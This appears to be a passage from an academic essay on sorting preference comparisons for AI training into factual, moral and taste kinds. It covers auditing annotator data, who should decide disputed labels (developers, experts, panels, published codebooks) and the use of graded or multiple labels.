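Treating a factual comparison as moral may send it to a vote that cannot settle it. Treating a taste comparison as moral mostly wastes effort, because a panel has to debate poems about goldfish or the model sets out both sides of a question about pizza toppings. In the dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the 15 factual ones labelled as taste could therefore do more harm than the 30 taste ones labelled as moral, especially if some of the factual ones are about drugs.

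### Signs of a bad sort in the finished dataset

An auditor can also look for the three failures that Coyne identifies in how developers collect and use verdicts. The first, which he calls self-defeat, happens when parts of the process work against each other. For example, a developer may want to learn a community's standards but remove annotators who disagree with the designers. If the records show that a developer filtered taste or moral comparisons by agreement, either the labels or the filter must be wrong.

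Fragmentation happens when vague instructions, such as those for InstructGPT, lead annotators to answer different questions. To check for this, the auditor can ask a few annotators what they thought they were judging. If their answers differ, the coder can't sort the verdicts into one kind, and the developer should collect them again with clearer instructions.

Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of the process doesn't match what happened. A company might say that the public decides contested questions when its staff labelled most of those questions factual and settled them internally. An auditor can check for this by comparing the company's public statements with a list showing how each question was labelled and who decided it.

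Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much developers leave to annotators' discretion. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and pairs of answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o then judged which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, either every principle with a preference favoured the same answer, or no principle had a preference.

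When the principles agreed on the better answer, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the general preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling such choices arbitrary. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the annotators can't have been disobeying these 21, and they may have noticed something that the list omits or GPT-4o misjudged. GPT-4o departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because its own judgments defined the consensus.

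The method is still useful for finding hidden decisions. When principles conflict, the annotator's choice shows which one won. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism usually won, while being helpful and protecting free speech usually lost. Buyl and colleagues turn these results into weights with the same formula that links scores to verdicts in a reward model. For example, if avoiding harm beats being helpful in 75 of 100 conflicts, its weight is higher by about 1.1. A developer can publish a list of principles without stating their order of priority. Buyl and colleagues warn that leaving annotators so much unexamined discretion risks "alignment-washing", in which the process creates "a false sense of ethical compliance". An auditor should check whether coders have labelled any pairs as factual when the principles conflict, because the principles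 alone don't determine which response wins.

### Who should sort

Calling a question factual lets people with evidence decide it, while calling it moral leaves the decision to people with a claim to be heard. People therefore have a reason to call a question moral if they expect to lose on the evidence, or factual if they expect to lose a vote. A coder with no political motive can still make a political choice by picking a label.

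Researchers already disagree about such labels. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats "How will the war in Ukraine end?" as a request for an opinion, whereas the four tests would label it factual, with a date for checking the answer. The paper also reports that people and language models mistake value questions, such as whether deporting illegal immigrants to Rwanda is ethical, for requests for information. It calls its definition "a design choice rather than a consensus" and says that a different definition would change the labels on a substantial share of the prompts.

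Developers know their systems and can be held responsible for the result, but they also have the most to gain from a convenient label. A company can avoid controversy by labeling a settled factual question as moral and presenting both sides, or avoid a public vote by labeling a moral question as factual. Developers should therefore run the sorting, but others should also have a say in it.

Experts are the best people to ask whether evidence would settle a question. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report the news, experts wrote separate standards for factual, loaded, normative and open-ended prompts, among others. They drew on norms from journalism, government and political institutions, and *NewsBench* doesn't present these standards as the only or best definitions of neutrality. But experts can overreach by ruling on questions that evidence can't settle, as an economist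 would by deciding whether higher pay is worth the lost jobs.

Kazeev and Phan's proposal shows how easily evidence and values can merge. They want AI systems to meet a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. They argue that this standard has external benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on what a population prefers. They give support for hitting children as discipline as an example of a widespread view that AI systems shouldn't reproduce. Evidence can show that hitting children harms them, but they report that it is still lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so neither the evidence nor the law alone settles what parents may do. Their conclusion may well be right, but it includes a moral judgment that a "factual" label would hide.

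*A representative panel* has a better claim to decide which questions the public should settle. But many people confuse facts with opinions, and a panel could label an unpopular fact as a moral question. Kazeev and Phan point out that a legitimate process can also produce a bad result. A panel is most useful when it decides a small number of disputed labels after hearing from experts and the people affected.

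A published codebook lets outsiders see how coders apply labels. Kazeev and Phan propose something similar for their minimum standard. They would publish its versions with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. The filter for US political controversies shows why publication helps, since anyone who reads its wording can see which disputes it excludes. But organised groups can submit far more challenges than everyone else, so developers should judge a challenge by its reasons, not by how many people send it.

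A codebook also can't cover every case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that people must interpret general rules to apply them, and that their judgments may be hidden in instructions, tie-breaking or the merging of votes. He recommends recording the reasons. Some rules are only conventions. Larson and Leach found scanned cheques filed under both budgets and invoices, and assigned them to budgets because cheques were more common there. That is sensible for cheques, but a developer shouldn't classify a question as factual just because most coders have classified similar ones that way.

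The best arrangement combines these groups. The developer publishes the codebook, coders with different politics apply it, and experts advise on whether evidence would settle a question. A panel hears any remaining disputes, and the developer publishes the outcome and the reasons for it.

### Who sorts the sorters' disputes?

One objection is that someone must decide whether a disputed label goes to experts or to the panel. Experts should settle factual disputes and the public should settle moral ones, but here people disagree about which kind of question it is, so the same problem comes up again. Coyne faces a similar problem. He says his framework also applies to the question of how to resolve conflicts between values, so somebody has to choose whether designers, evidence or the public should decide it.

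The number of disputes should fall at each step. If coders disagree about 10% of labels, and reviewers disagree about where to send 10% of those, 1% of the comparisons remain in dispute. The real figure would probably be higher, because reviewers are likely to disagree about the same comparisons that coders do.

Courts face the same regress. People can dispute which court should hear a case, and another court may have to rule on that, but eventually one ruling ends the case, even though the judges may be wrong. Razeghi notes that legal systems accept such discretion as long as it is structured, reviewable and justified. A developer can similarly name a final body, require it to give reasons and let people reopen a label when new evidence appears.

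Sorting is still possible despite this objection, but no sort is completely neutral, because the people who choose the final body have some influence over every contested label. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, since even who counts as a side in a political dispute may be contested.

While coders disagree about a label, the developer can look for a way to handle the question that is acceptable under either label. If they can't agree whether a question about immigration is factual or moral, the model can report the evidence accurately and leave the value judgment to the user. This won't always be possible, since the developer sometimes has to choose between answering and refusing.

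### Graded and multiple labels

Another response is to let coders give a comparison more than one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, with a "response set", in which the rater picks every reasonable option. Two coders who both think a comparison could be factual or moral may choose differently, and so appear to disagree, if they have to pick one label, but their labels match if they can pick both.

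A developer could also record a grade, such as 70% factual and 30% moral, but this could mean that seven of ten coders chose "factual", that one coder is 70% sure, or that the comparison contains both kinds of difference. A pair with both kinds, such as the two abortion essays, needs a label for each difference, so coders should use grades only for uncertainty about a label.

Grades can help a developer decide how to treat an uncertain comparison. Suppose a comparison has a 70% chance of being factual and a 30% chance of being moral. Treating a factual comparison as moral would waste some of a panel's time, a loss of 1, while treating a moral one as factual would hide an important decision, a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if the developer treats the comparison as factual and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if the developer treats it as moral, so the panel should see it even though it is probably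 factual. If the comparison were about a drug dose and a delay could injure someone, treating it as factual could easily have the lower expected loss.

Someone has to choose those costs, and that may itself be a moral choice. The 70% may also be wrong, because ten coders with similar politics can all lean the same way. A grade is therefore most useful when it comes with each coder's label and reasons, so that another auditor can check them.
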